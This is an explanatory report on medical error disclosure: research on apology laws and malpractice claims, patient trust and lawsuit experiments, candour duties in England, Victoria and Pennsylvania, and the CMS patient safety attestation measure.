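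Ho and Liu (2009), in *Does Sorry Work?*, tested these predictions with records from the National Practitioner Data Bank, the federal register of malpractice payments. Because states passed their laws in different years, they could use a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in states that adopted a law with the change over the same years in states that didn't. If average payments fell by $10,000 in the adopting states and rose by $20,000 elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a reduction of $30,000. In simplified form, the equation is

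payment = state effect + year effect + *β* × (law in force) + controls + error,

where *β* is the effect of the law. The state effect allows for places where payments are always high, and the year effect for national trends. The controls include other malpractice reforms, such as caps on damages.

In the 2009 draft of the paper Ho and Liu published in 2011, the number of settled cases rose by about 10 to 15 percent in the three to five years after an apology law took effect. That could mean more claims or faster settlements. To tell which, they looked at insignificant injuries, since those cases usually close within a few years. The number of these cases fell by 16 to 18 percent, so they concluded that the laws sped up settlement and reduced claims. At any given time, cases with the most severe injuries were 25 percent more likely to settle in states with a law, and payments in those cases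 were $58,000 to $73,000 lower.

*What's an Apology Worth?*, a companion paper Ho and Liu also published in 2011, used 234,826 payment reports for events from 1991 to 2009 and found that apology laws reduced the average payment by $32,342, or 12.8 percent. The reductions were concentrated in certain kinds of cases, including obstetrics, anesthesia, injuries to infants and failures to diagnose.

The main weakness is that the register lists only claims that ended in a payment, so it omits lawsuits in which the patient got nothing, even though the doctor still had to go through them. It also leaves out payments that hospitals made in their own name, which Ho and Liu put at about 20 percent of cases, based on earlier research.

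Insurers may have paid about as much in total even though the average payment fell. If the number of payments rose by 10 to 15 percent while the average fell by 12.8 percent, the total would have been between 4 percent lower and unchanged. This is a rough calculation because the estimates come from separate analyses. If Ho and Liu are right that cases were merely closing sooner, the number of payments should later have fallen back, but the data may end too early to show it. Cases took nearly four years on average to resolve, and many states had passed their laws only a few years before the data ended.

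### McMichael and colleagues: more lawsuits against non-surgeons

*"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) used data that avoided the worst of these gaps. A large malpractice insurer provided records of every claim against about 90 percent of the doctors in one specialty between 2004 and 2011, whether or not the patient received money. More than half of all claims end without a payment, so the federal register would have missed most of them.

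The specialty includes both doctors who operate and doctors who only see patients in an office, so the researchers could compare the two groups while keeping the general range of illnesses the same. The number of doctors was about 9,000, according to a Newswise summary. The published analysis covers only partial apology laws because very few states had full ones.

| Outcome after a state adopted a partial apology law | Surgeons | Non-surgeons |
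|---|---|---|
| Chance of facing any claim | No substantial change | No substantial change |
| Chance of facing a lawsuit | No substantial change | About 46 percent higher |
| Average payment | No substantial change | More than doubled |

The percentages for non-surgeons come from Newswise. The article itself gives the chance of a lawsuit as almost one and a half times the national average. If 20 in every 1,000 non-surgeons were sued in a year without an apology law, a 46 percent rise would mean about 29 were sued with one.

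These results are better evidence about lawsuits than Ho and Liu's, because the federal register can't show how many patients sued. They are less general, because they cover one specialty and one insurer. The identities of both are confidential, so other researchers can't easily check the result or judge whether the specialty is typical.

The finding on payments is less certain than the finding on lawsuits. In the 2016 draft by McMichael and colleagues, which included full laws, those laws reduced the average payment by $65,000, mostly because more claims ended with no payment. Both the draft and the published article report that lawsuits against non-surgeons increased. In the draft, the increase was 50 percent under partial laws and 75 percent under full laws.

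*The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice* argues that the laws have probably failed because most of them don't protect admissions of error. That suggests a popular proposal, which is for states to pass full laws that do. The draft's results don't support passing full laws to reduce lawsuits, and Ho and Liu found no significant difference between the two types of law. But only about five states have full laws to study, so neither result is strong enough to rule out that they reduce lawsuits.

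### Does an apology reveal the error?

McMichael and colleagues attribute their results to asymmetric information, meaning that the doctor knows more than the patient about whether anyone made a mistake. An apology can tell a patient about an error they would never have discovered, which gives them a reason to claim. Even if the law keeps the apology out of court, the patient still knows about the error. In the break-even formula for disclosure, this would increase the share of silent patients who decide to claim.

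If this account is right, apology laws should have a larger effect when errors are harder to see. *The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice* gives the example of a patient who becomes septic after gallbladder surgery. He is likely to wonder whether the surgery caused it, even if the surgeon never apologizes. If he becomes septic after ten years of visits to the same family doctor, he may not suspect a mistake until that doctor apologizes. The published results fit this prediction, because the laws made little difference for surgeons and a large difference for non-surgeons.

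The unchanged number of claims doesn't fit as well, because non-surgeons should have faced more claims of every kind if apologies were alerting patients to errors they hadn't known about. Instead, their chance of being sued increased. McMichael suggests a modified explanation in *Apology Not Accepted* (2019), by the trade journalist John Commins. He says the apology confirms what the patient already suspects, so the patient collects more and better evidence, refuses a low offer and stays in the case longer. This could explain both the lawsuits and the higher payments, but it describes patients who would have claimed anyway.

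Bad apologies could produce the same pattern. A doctor who has heard that apologies are now safe may offer a vague or late one, and a patient who was ready to settle may become angry enough to sue. Ho and Liu also raise the possibility that patients value an apology less when they know it carries no legal risk. Neither explanation requires the patient to learn about a hidden error, but they don't clearly predict that surgeons would be unaffected.

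Malpractice premiums also complicate the contrast between surgeons and non-surgeons. *Insuring Apologies* (McMichael, 2021) examined 19 years of premiums and found that apology laws raised them by 10 to 16 percent in three specialties. General surgeons paid about $5,000 more a year, internists $1,700 more and obstetricians $7,200 more. If surgical patients already know when something has gone wrong, surgeons' premiums should have changed much less. Insurers may have been slow to notice that surgeons' risk hadn't changed, or the single specialty in the 2019 study may not represent other surgeons.

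Ho and Liu's findings on missed diagnoses also point the other way. Missed diagnoses are hard for patients to recognize, yet they were among the errors for which payments fell most. Ho and Liu had predicted a larger benefit where patients were more uncertain about the doctor's performance, because an apology would then do more to show good intentions. Both research teams expected uncertainty to matter, but in opposite directions, and each found some support in its own data. The register can't settle the disagreement because it leaves out unpaid claims.

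Patients may also know more today than they did when these studies were done. Federal rules finalized in 2020 give them full access to their electronic health records, and a patient who can read there about a wrong dose has less to learn from an apology.

### Did doctors practice less defensively?

Doctors practice defensive medicine when they order tests or procedures mainly to avoid being sued. If apology laws made lawsuits less of a threat, doctors should do less of this. McMichael tested this in *The Failure of "Sorry"* with records of more than 1.6 million hospital stays for heart attacks, about a quarter of all heart attacks between 1999 and 2011. Heart specialists face a high risk of lawsuits, so any change should have been easier to detect among them.

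McMichael found no evidence that apology laws changed which treatments patients received, but caps on damages for pain and suffering reduced intensive treatment in the same kind of patients. Apology laws were followed by longer hospital stays, which he takes as a sign of more defensive medicine. He also found some evidence of higher mortality.

The result on treatments is the most useful because it contradicts what supporters of the laws would expect. The longer stays are harder to interpret, since a hospital may keep patients longer for many reasons unrelated to lawsuits. It's also hard to see how a rule about courtroom evidence would cause heart attack patients to die. That finding could mean that the states with apology laws differed from the others in ways the analysis didn't account for.

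### Nobody counted the apologies

None of these studies recorded whether a doctor apologized. Ho and Liu acknowledge that their data don't show which doctors apologized, and neither do the insurer's claims, the premiums or the hospital records. *The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice* credits Ho and Liu with finding that the laws increased apologies, but that was a prediction of their model that they couldn't check.

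The studies therefore estimate the average effect of passing a law across all doctors, including those who kept quiet or had never heard of the law. The $32,342 reduction is an effect of the laws, not the value of an apology, despite the paper's title. Suppose the laws led to an extra apology in one of every ten paid cases. For those apologies alone to reduce the average payment by 12.8 percent, each would have to save 128 percent of a typical payment, which is impossible. Either the laws changed what doctors said in many more cases, or much of the reduction came from patients losing evidence they could otherwise have used.

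The same problem affects the increase in lawsuits, which could come from a few disastrous apologies, many slightly unhelpful ones, or other changes in the states that passed laws. A doctor can't tell from these averages whether to apologize to a particular patient. The National Law Review commentary tells North Carolina doctors that there is "no downside" to a prompt and compassionate explanation. McMichael and colleagues advise doctors not to apologize outside a disclosure program. Both go further than the evidence, and the second considers only the doctor's liability, not what the patient needs to know.

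Researchers could get better evidence by linking an insurer's claims to records of what doctors told patients, before and after a state changed its apology law. They would still need to account for doctors choosing when to apologize, since doctors may do so most often when the error is obvious or the family is already upset.

### Why programs and laws give different results

Hospitals with communication-and-resolution programs mostly reported fewer claims or no clear change, while the best data on apology laws show more lawsuits against non-surgeons. Both findings can be right, because an apology law changes only what a jury may hear. It doesn't require anyone to investigate the injury, explain it, pay for it or learn how to talk about it.

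A doctor who missed a tumor on a scan in a state with a partial law might say "I'm so sorry this happened" and stop there, because the law doesn't protect anything more. The patient would then suspect a mistake but have no explanation and no help with the cost of treatment, and a lawyer may be the only person who offers to find out what happened. In a hospital with a full program, the patient would have less need to sue, because the hospital would explain the error and, if the care had been unreasonable, offer compensation.

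The comparison also favors the programs for reasons unrelated to how well they work. Hospitals chose to start them, whereas a state law applies to every doctor, including those who would handle the conversation badly. The gap between programs and laws is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the published figures.

Disclosure programs don't seem to need an apology law to start. The University of Michigan Health System began its program in 2001, and Michigan had no apology law until 2011. In those ten years, a patient's lawyer could have told a jury about a doctor's apology, yet the health system still reported fewer lawsuits. An apology law might make it easier for a more cautious hospital to start a program, but no study has tested whether hospitals in states with these laws are more likely to do so.

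## What does disclosure do to patients' trust?

Several experiments have found that people who know about a medical error trust the doctor more when the doctor admits the mistake and apologizes than when the doctor only expresses regret. These experiments did not cover patients who would otherwise never have found out about the error, and disclosure will probably lower those patients' trust. Disclosure affects the wish to sue much less than it affects trust.

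Debates about disclosure often treat four patient reactions as one: trust in the clinician, willingness to return, intention to sue and emotional recovery, which takes some patients longer than others. Trust is the patient's belief that the doctor is honest and competent. Willingness to return is about what the patient does next, such as keeping the same doctor, finding another or avoiding medical care.

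A patient can have one of these reactions without the others. A woman whose doctor overlooked her drug allergy might believe every word of his apology and still find a new doctor, because his honesty won't prevent another mistake. She might sue him without being angry, because she can't work and needs the money. Another patient might distrust the surgeon who injured him but go back anyway, because the nearest other hospital is two hours away.

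### Admitting the error or only regretting it

Much of the evidence on trust comes from people who imagined being patients. *Health plan members' views about disclosure of medical errors* (2004) reports on a questionnaire mailed to 1,500 adults in a New England health plan, about two-thirds of whom replied. In the story they read, a doctor either failed to check for a penicillin allergy or didn't properly monitor a patient's epilepsy medication. The result was either life-threatening or less serious. The doctor then either accepted responsibility and apologized, or expressed regret without apologizing or accepting responsibility. The researchers assigned the eight versions at random.

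Members who read the full disclosure reported more trust and satisfaction and a better emotional response, and they were less likely to say they would change doctors. They were less likely to want legal advice in only one of the four combinations of error and outcome. In the other three, a fairly high share of members would have sought legal advice even after a full disclosure.

The researchers called the vaguer conversation "nondisclosure", a confusing name because the questionnaire had already described the error to everyone who answered. The study therefore compares two ways of talking to an informed patient, and it can't show what happens when a patient hears nothing.

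Two years later, some of the same researchers showed 407 health plan members videos instead of written dialogue. The vague response again reduced trust and made people more likely to change doctors, for both types of error. It increased the desire for legal advice only in the allergy case. Perhaps viewers saw the overlooked allergy as an obvious blunder and the poor monitoring as more of a judgment call, but the experiment didn't test this. Neither a good existing relationship with the doctor nor an offer to waive the costs of the error made a detectable difference.

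In *Disclosing Medical Errors to Patients*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2009) also used videos, which showed doctors disclosing one of three adverse events. The 200 volunteers from Baltimore rated doctors more highly and trusted them more when they apologized and accepted responsibility. The volunteers' impression of what the doctor had said seemed to matter more than the actual script. That could mean doctors have to check whether patients recognized the apology. But viewers who liked a doctor may also have remembered an apology he never made, in which case their trust shaped their impression rather than resulting from it. Like the questionnaire study, *Disclosing Medical Errors to Patients* warns that even a full apology may not change the desire to sue.

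### Sympathy without responsibility

Most state apology laws protect "I'm sorry this happened" but not "It was my fault", so it matters whether patients value sympathy without an admission of fault. Benjamin and colleagues give the example of a neighbor, who can be sorry that your dog died or can apologize for hitting it with his car.

Two experiments on settlement offers tested a similar distinction. University employees imagined that a neighborhood acquaintance had hit them while cycling, broken their arm, and offered to cover their out-of-pocket costs. The cyclist either gave no apology, said he was sorry they were hurt, or said he was sorry and the accident was all his fault.

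| What the cyclist said | Would accept the offer | Would reject it | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apology | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| Sympathy only | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Sympathy and an admission of fault | 73% | About 14% | About 14% |

People who heard the full apology expected less damage to the relationship (2.0 on a five-point scale) than those who heard only sympathy (3.5) or no apology (3.3). They were also less angry and more confident that the cyclist would be careful in future. Sympathy alone had about the same effect as no apology on all of these measures.

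The settlement percentages come from groups of only about 20 people, so a few different answers would change them a lot. In the second experiment, with 361 people, apologies had no significant effect on the decision to settle, but a full apology again improved people's opinion of the cyclist.

The second experiment also varied how badly the pedestrian was hurt and how clearly the cyclist was at fault. When the fault was clear, people who heard only sympathy expected the cyclist to be less careful in future than people who heard no apology did. When the injury was severe, those who heard only sympathy blamed him more and thought less of his offer. When the fault was unclear or the injury minor, people judged sympathy to be a better apology than none.

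If patients react in the same way, a sentence that suits one stage of a hospital's response could damage the next. In the first hour after a scan shows a surgical sponge inside a patient, "I'm so sorry this happened" is reasonable because nobody knows how it got there. A month later, once the review has found that the staff miscounted the sponges, those words would sound evasive.

Some participants also learned whether a court could use the cyclist's apology against him. They suspected a legal motive more often when the law protected the apology, but they rated it just as sincere. This is evidence against Ho and Liu's suggestion that patients value an apology less when it carries no legal risk.

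Surveys of patients suggest the same thing, although a patient may need treatment from the doctor who made the error, while the injured pedestrian doesn't need it from the cyclist. *Action after Adverse Events in Healthcare*, a literature review, describes a 2012 study by Gu and Itoh of 934 hospital patients and relatives in China, which found a large gap between how readily they would accept a full apology and a partial one.

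### Why the wish to sue barely changes

The most detailed test of whether apologies affect lawsuits is the study Lesaca cited in his article on apology laws. Arbel-Groissman, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *On the Influence of Apologies on the Likelihood of Lawsuits*, took ten real accounts of disappointing medical care from Reddit and edited them so that the patient was always the writer's parent. To each account they added either nothing or one sentence in which the caregiver expressed remorse, admitted responsibility or offered to put things right.

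In one experiment, 395 Americans each read four accounts and rated the physical damage, the emotional damage and how likely they would be to sue. In the other, 720 Americans compared pairs of accounts and chose the one more likely to make them sue. People agreed closely on which cases deserved a lawsuit, and both kinds of damage strongly predicted their answers. None of the three apologies had a significant effect overall in either experiment.

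The main analysis held emotional damage constant, so it would miss the effect of an apology that works by reducing distress, as apologies might. Separate analyses of each account, with and without the damage ratings, partly address this weakness. The apology was linked to the wish to sue in only one of the ten accounts, a hospital's diagnostic error that caused permanent damage. With ten accounts to check, one such result could easily be chance.

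Arbel-Groissman and colleagues also searched 3,815 Reddit posts about medical care for signs that the writers later considered legal action. They found 55 people who went on to post about the same event in a legal forum. This analysis is closer to real life, but it provides little evidence about apologies because the posts rarely mentioned one. The researchers warn against concluding that apologies never help, since a single written sentence of apology lacks tone of voice, conversation and follow-up.

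The result isn't limited to Americans. Bijleveld, Blažević and colleagues (2023), in *Medical Errors: Impact of Apology and Admission on the Resolution and Compensation of Claims*, gave 327 people in ten countries a story about a medical error. Whether the doctor admitted the error and apologized did not affect their preference for a civil court case or mediation, or the damages they thought suitable. Yet the researchers found that the absence of an apology was particularly aggravating.

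This makes sense if the main purpose of a claim is to pay for the injury, since an apology doesn't replace lost wages. In the New England survey, 83 percent of members favored financial compensation when an error caused harm, but only 12.7 percent did when it caused none.

Experiments like these can't test another common motive for suing. A commentary on AHRQ PSNet, the federal agency's patient safety website, suggests that patients perhaps most often sue because they see no other way to find out what happened. Participants in these experiments already know what happened because they read it in the scenario. For real patients, a full account from the hospital might remove that reason to sue.

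People also sue less often than they say they would. In the chart reviews from New York, Utah and Colorado, very few negligently injured patients made a claim. Finding a lawyer and spending years on a case is much harder than ticking a box to say you would seek legal advice.

### Patients who were really harmed

The Betsy Lehman Center describes a 2024 study, co-written by physician Lauge Sokol-Hessner, of American patients who reported a harmful medical error in a survey. The emotional impact lasted at least a month for 30.8 percent of them, and a year or more for another 20.4 percent. Patients who received poor communication or none were 4.5 times more likely to have emotional effects for more than a year.

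That difference is large, but poor communication may not have caused all of it. The Massachusetts interviews by Lopez and colleagues suggested that staff may avoid patients with lasting injuries. Those patients would probably suffer longer whatever anyone told them. Patients who are still angry after a year may also remember the conversation as worse than it was.

Like the scenario experiments, the survey covers only people who knew about the error.

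Lopez and colleagues also found that patients who had heard about the event from staff rated their hospital care higher. Disclosure may have improved their opinion of the hospital, or hospitals with attentive staff may both disclose more and give better care in other ways.

There is less evidence on whether patients return. A 2019 study by the Betsy Lehman Center linked open communication to less avoidance of health care and smaller emotional effects. Sigall Bell, a physician who studies communication with patients, pointed out at the center's forum that clinicians can't see a patient who stays home because she has lost trust in the system. A hospital that asks only its current patients about trust will therefore miss those who stopped coming.

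*Video-Based Communication Assessment of Physician Error Disclosure Skills by Crowdsourced Laypeople* (White, King and colleagues, 2022) reports a direct test of whether people who only imagine harm judge disclosures like people who have experienced it. The researchers recorded 20 doctors in training as they responded to an actor playing a patient with a delayed diagnosis of breast cancer. Eight patient advocates who had experienced serious medical harm, either personally or in their family, rated the recordings, as did 42 members of the public.

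The advocates gave the doctors an average score of 3.19 out of 5, compared with 3.55 from the public, but the two groups largely agreed on which doctors did well and which did badly (a correlation of 0.82). Scenario studies may therefore reliably show which of two responses is better but overestimate how satisfied an injured patient would be with either. However, there were only eight advocates, and they came from a network that promotes communication-and-resolution programs.

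### What patients want to hear

In focus groups with doctors and patients, patients believed that disclosure of an error would increase their trust, according to the University of Washington's *Doctors should consider providing more information to patients about medical errors* (2003). They wanted to be fully informed about the error and expected an apology. Across surveys and interviews, most patients want the doctor to say that an error occurred, what happened and why, and what it means for their health. They also want an apology and want to know what the hospital will do about the error.

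*Public preferences and attitudes towards the disclosure of medical errors*, a survey in Iran, found that, apart from learning what had happened and why, people cared most about steps to prevent further errors. They felt that such steps gave some value to what the patient had suffered. They also thought people would be less inclined to complain if the doctor who made the mistake disclosed it than if another doctor did.

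A list of wishes doesn't show which statements improve the conversation. Grossniklaus, D'Addario and colleagues (2025), in *Error disclosure*, analyzed recordings from 102 doctors in training. In the simulated case, a clinic had overlooked a suspicious mammogram for a year, and the patient now had a lump. An actor playing the patient first asked whether the lump had been visible on last year's test, then became frightened and tearful, and finally said that she no longer trusted the medical system. Members of the public rated the doctors' responses to each of these three moments on a five-point scale.

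The researchers then estimated how much higher a response scored when it included each element, holding the other elements constant. The sentences below are illustrations.

| Element | How it might sound | Link with the public's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the error | "I should have acted on that report, and I didn't." | 0.48 points higher in the first response, 0.18 in the second |
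| What happened | "The report recommended a biopsy." | No clear link |
| How the result was missed | "I overlooked it when I reviewed your chart." | No clear link |
| What it means for the patient | "We could have found this a year ago." | 0.19 points higher in the second response |
| Next steps in her care | "I'll arrange the biopsy today." | 0.18 points higher in the second response, 0.17 in the third |
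| Investigation and prevention | "We're changing how we track these results." | 0.34 points higher in the first response |
| Apology | "I'm sorry I missed it." | 0.34 points higher in the first response |

A gain of 0.48 points is sizable, about as large as the typical difference between two doctors' scores. Most of the doctors mentioned the old mammogram result in their first response, so the raters had few responses without it for comparison. The lack of a link for factual explanations therefore doesn't mean that patients are indifferent to facts.

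The ratings are also slightly circular. Raters scored each doctor partly on accountability and on the apology, so a doctor who accepted responsibility and apologized was almost bound to score higher. A doctor who takes responsibility may also have a warmer voice, which the raters would hear but the written transcripts wouldn't capture.

Perhaps the most useful finding is that different responses helped at different times. Accepting responsibility and apologizing made the most difference when the patient first asked about the mammogram. When she later said she no longer trusted anyone, another apology had no clear effect, but empathy raised the score by 0.36 points and offering to work with her raised it by 0.24.

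Ninety percent of the doctors apologized at some point, but only 29 percent accepted responsibility in their first response, and only 58 percent ever acknowledged that the patient's diagnosis or care had been delayed. Some patients would have received an apology without learning of the delay.

### How a poor disclosure adds to the harm

Benjamin and colleagues use the term "compounded harm" for further injury that a patient suffers after the original event, including from the way the hospital talks about it. One of their examples is the phrase "unanticipated event," which may leave a patient wondering why nobody anticipated the event or whether there was more than one. "Investigation" can suggest a crime, and "settlement" can sound like hush money. The writers base these judgments on their experience with hospital programs and didn't measure patients' reactions to the words.

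An accurate statement can still hurt a patient. In the mammogram study, one young doctor told the patient that an earlier diagnosis might not have made a huge difference. That could be true, but she had just learned that the clinic had overlooked a warning of cancer, and the doctor was already playing down the consequences. Responses that minimized or excused the error tended to get lower scores, but only five or six doctors gave each kind, so the difference could be due to chance.

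Delayed disclosure gives patients a second reason to be angry. According to the commentary on AHRQ PSNet, a patient who learns about an error later and suspects a cover-up is likely to be far angrier than one who got a straightforward explanation and apology at the start. This is an experienced clinician's opinion, but the reasoning is sound. If a patient reads about a wrong dose in her records six months later, instead of hearing about it the same afternoon, she has to forgive the mistake and also understand why several people who knew about it didn't tell her.

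A good first conversation can also fail if nobody follows up. Suppose a doctor promises to find out why a patient received the wrong drug, and the review then takes four months without an update. The patient doesn't know whether the hospital is still working on it, has found something embarrassing or has forgotten. Sokol-Hessner told the Betsy Lehman Center's forum that poor communication and a lack of follow-up are safety risks in themselves. No study described here separates the effect of a missing follow-up from that of a bad first conversation, so it isn't clear which does more damage.

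Doctors who fear making these mistakes may say nothing, which Bell thinks makes matters worse. The experiments mostly support her, since clumsy sympathy did worse than silence only on some measures, and only when the injury was severe or the fault was clear. A doctor who doesn't yet know the cause can at least set a date for the next conversation and keep to it, even if there is nothing new to report.

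### When honesty can't save trust

Some injuries end the relationship whatever the doctor says. In the New England experiments, both the wording and the severity of the outcome affected people's reactions. Michelle Anderson, a nurse and patient advocate who was harmed by medical care, told the Betsy Lehman Center's forum that the harm had shattered her belief that health care was there to improve her life. A parent whose child has died from an overdose may accept that the hospital was completely honest and still never want to return.

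A loss of trust after disclosure can be appropriate. If a surgeon has made the same serious mistake three times, a patient who learns this is right to trust him less. A hospital that judged its disclosures only by how much trust patients kept would count this as a bad result.

### The patient who never finds out

The hardest comparison for disclosure is with patients who never learn of the mistake. They trust their doctors as much as before, aren't angry, and have no reason to sue. None of the experiments included such patients. Researchers could add a group that gets the same medical story without any mention of a mistake, and this group would very likely report the most trust.

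Some clinicians treat this as a reason to stay silent. In *The views and experiences of patients and health‐care professionals on the disclosure of adverse events*, a review of interview studies, health care professionals assumed that patients would rather not know about an error that wasn't obvious. One said their job was to relieve anxiety, "not to create it".

Few patients seem to want medical errors kept from them. In *Which medical error to disclose to patients and by whom*, a survey of 902 people in Saudi Arabia, only 4.5 percent preferred not to hear about errors at all. Sixty percent wanted to hear about errors that caused even minor harm, and another 35.5 percent also wanted to hear about near misses. A doctor who assumes that a patient would rather not know will usually be wrong. Asking patients in advance lets the few who don't want to know say so.

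Silence also protects trust only for as long as the secret lasts. Let *T*₀ be the patient's trust before the error, *T*₁ the trust that remains after an honest disclosure, and *T*₂ the trust that remains if the patient discovers a concealed error. If the chance of discovery is *p*, concealment leaves average trust of (1 − *p*)*T*₀ + *pT*₂. Honesty does better when

*p* > (*T*₀ − *T*₁) / (*T*₀ − *T*₂).

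In an invented example, a patient's trust starts at 8 out of 10, falls to 6 after an honest conversation about an error, and would fall to 2 if the patient discovered a cover-up. Honesty then preserves more trust on average than concealment if the chance of discovery is above one in three. Nobody has measured all three levels in the same patients. The chance of discovery has probably grown since patients gained full access to their electronic records, but it is still close to zero for some errors.

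The case against concealment therefore can't rest on the risk of getting caught. Trust is useful to a patient when it helps him decide whose advice to follow, and it can do that only if it depends on how the doctor has behaved. A doctor who hides an error keeps the patient's trust by withholding a fact that might change it. The doctor also benefits from the silence, which makes him a poor judge of whether it is good for the patient.

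The mammogram case shows how this kind of trust can be dangerous. In the version White and colleagues used, the patient tells her doctor that when she didn't hear from the office, she assumed everything was normal. Because she trusted the clinic to tell her if anything was wrong, she went a year without the biopsy she needed.

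## Does requiring disclosure make it happen?

Legal duties to disclose seem to have made some hospitals respond to harm more consistently, but there is no good estimate of how many more patients learn about errors because of them. Regulators can also make hospitals state publicly whether they have a communication-and-resolution program (CRP), as the United States began doing in 2026, or leave the decision to each hospital. Benjamin and Gallagher write that most countries have avoided legal mandates, with the United Kingdom and Australia as notable exceptions.

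Requiring disclosure may not change much. Two years after the Joint Commission began requiring it in 2001, staff at Massachusetts hospitals were telling patients about only 40 percent of the adverse events that the patients later described. Nobody had measured the rate before 2001, so the requirement may have helped, but it hadn't made disclosure routine.

### Duties in England, Victoria and Pennsylvania

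England's duty of candour followed a public inquiry into very poor care at a hospital in Stafford. It has applied to National Health Service hospitals since November 2014 and to other registered providers since April 2015. The duty falls on the organization, while doctors and nurses have a separate professional duty to be honest with patients.

| Place and year | What triggers the duty | What the patient must get | Deadline |
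|---|---|---|---|
| England, 2014 | An unintended or unexpected incident that has caused or could cause death, moderate or severe harm, or prolonged psychological harm | An account in person and an apology, then a written version and the results of any enquiries | As soon as reasonably practicable |
| Victoria, 2022 | Unintended or unexpected harm that is at least moderate, or prolonged psychological harm | An apology, a meeting, and a written report of the hospital's review | Apology within 24 hours, meeting within 10 business days, review usually within 50 |
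| Pennsylvania, 2002 | A "serious event", meaning a death or an unanticipated injury that needs extra care | A written disclosure | Seven days |

None of these triggers depends on negligence, so a hospital can't avoid the duty by deciding that its care was reasonable. In England, the hospital would have to tell the patient about the surgical sponge in his abdomen in person, share everything it knew so far, and describe the enquiries still to come. The duty wouldn't require it to offer him compensation. He might not get an admission of fault at the first meeting either, because the regulation defines an apology as an expression of sorrow or regret. "I'm sorry this happened" would meet that definition, although in experiments those words did badly when the fault was clear.

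An English hospital that fails to notify a patient of an error commits a criminal offense, but the maximum fine is £2,500. The regulator, the Care Quality Commission, brought its first prosecution in 2020 against a hospital trust in Plymouth. The trust had been slow to explain and apologize for what happened to a 91-year-old woman who died after an endoscopy. It had to pay £12,565, most of it for legal costs. If a hospital thought it had a one in 20 chance of getting caught, its expected fine would be at most £125, far less than a malpractice claim. Managers probably worry more about bad publicity and a poor inspection rating. But all of these penalties depend on somebody discovering the failure, and a patient who never learns of an error can't complain that the hospital hid it.

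In 2024 the Department of Health and Social Care asked patients, staff and organizations how the duty was working. Many respondents said that staff didn't understand it well and that providers followed it inconsistently. People with a grievance are more likely to respond, so the replies aren't a reliable measure of how often providers comply. But they do show that ten years after the duty became law, basic questions such as which incidents trigger it were still unsettled.

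Victoria's law is more detailed and sets a deadline for each step. Harrison and colleagues studied how hospitals there put it into practice. According to Benjamin and Gallagher's summary, the duty helped make responses to harm more reliable, but hospitals had significant trouble fitting rigid requirements to complex and varied cases. Such cases might include a newborn whose brain injury isn't clear for months, or a patient in intensive care whose family is in no state to attend a formal meeting ten days later. The finding is encouraging about what hospitals do once they have recognized a case, but it doesn't show whether the law led them to recognize more cases.

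Pennsylvania's rule is simpler and weaker. A facility must send the patient a written disclosure within seven days of the event or its discovery, and the disclosure does not count as an admission of liability. An investigation under CANDOR takes 30 to 45 days, so the letter will often go out before anyone knows the cause. After a tenfold overdose of insulin, for example, the facility could meet the deadline with a truthful letter that mentioned only the patient's low blood sugar.

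The UK government introduced another candour law, the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, in September 2025. As introduced, it covers health care because NHS bodies are public authorities, but it deals mainly with how officials and authorities behave toward inquiries, investigations and inquests. It could help a family at an inquest into a hospital death, but a patient still on the ward would depend on the 2014 duty.

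### A public "Yes" or "No"

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has a Patient Safety Structural Measure that requires a hospital to answer "Yes" or "No" to 25 statements about its safety practices, five in each of five domains. The measure doesn't require the hospital to run a CRP or tell patients anything. According to Quality Reporting Center (2025), it is meant to drive improvement by treating harm as the result of system failure rather than individual error.

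Hospitals first answered in spring 2026, about their practices in 2025. The answer period normally runs from April 1 to May 15, but in 2026 hospitals had until Monday, May 18, because the deadline moves to the next business day when May 15 falls on a Friday or a weekend (Quality Reporting Center, 2026). UW Medicine says that more than 5,000 facilities had to answer, but the true number may be lower because critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, can choose whether to take part.

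Two of the 25 statements, both in the domain on accountability and transparency, concern CRPs. In the first, as worded on the form hospitals fill in (CDC's *57.133 Patient Safety Attestation*), a hospital declares that it has "a defined, evidence-based communication and resolution program reliably implemented after harm events", with CANDOR as an example. In the second, which Sokol-Hessner and colleagues quote, the hospital declares that it "uses standard measures to track the performance of" its program and "reports these measures to the governing board at least quarterly".

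Under CDC's *Patient Safety Structural Measure Protocol* (2026), a hospital earns one point for a domain only if it answers "Yes" to all five statements. The total runs from zero to five. The all-or-nothing scoring makes the total a poor guide to whether a hospital has a CRP, as four invented hospitals show.

| Hospital | "Yes" answers | Where it answered "No" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 of 25 | Having a CRP | 4 |
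| B | 24 of 25 | Displaying safety figures on its wards | 4 |
| C | 20 of 25 | All five statements on accountability and transparency | 4 |
| D | 20 of 25 | One statement in each domain, none of them about CRPs | 0 |

Hospital D says it has a program and tracks its results but gets the lowest possible score, while Hospital A has no program and gets a 4. The total goes to CMS for publication, and only a 5 guarantees that a hospital has claimed a CRP. Hospitals that share a Medicare certification number all receive the lowest score among them. If one earns a 4 and the other a 2, both appear as a 2.

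The timing rule is more generous. A hospital can answer "Yes" if it carried out a practice at any time between January 1 and December 31. That makes sense for a one-time step such as adopting a strategic plan, but it fits badly with a program that is supposed to be "reliably implemented". A hospital that started its CRP in November and used it for two patients could answer "Yes" under the timing rule, while a stricter reader of the statement would answer "No". The published score would not show which reading the hospital had used.

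Medicare payment depends on answering, whatever the answers are. Hospitals that don't meet the reporting requirements lose a quarter of their annual Medicare payment increase, according to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). The increase for 2027 is 2.3 percent, so a hospital with $100 million in Medicare inpatient payments would lose well under $1 million by leaving the form blank. If it answered "No" to all 25 statements, it would lose nothing. Missouri Hospital Association's *Patient Safety Structural Measures* also tells members that payment depends on reporting rather than on the answers, but warns that a low public score can hurt patients' view of the hospital.

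An honest hospital with a weak program therefore gets the same payment as one that exaggerates, but a worse public score. Patients For Patient Safety US's *Guardians PSSM* predicts "pressure to 'check the box'" for this reason. The group has asked patients to write about harm they experienced and whether a missing practice would have made a difference. These stories may persuade some hospital leaders to take the statements seriously, but they can't show whether a particular hospital's "Yes" was true.

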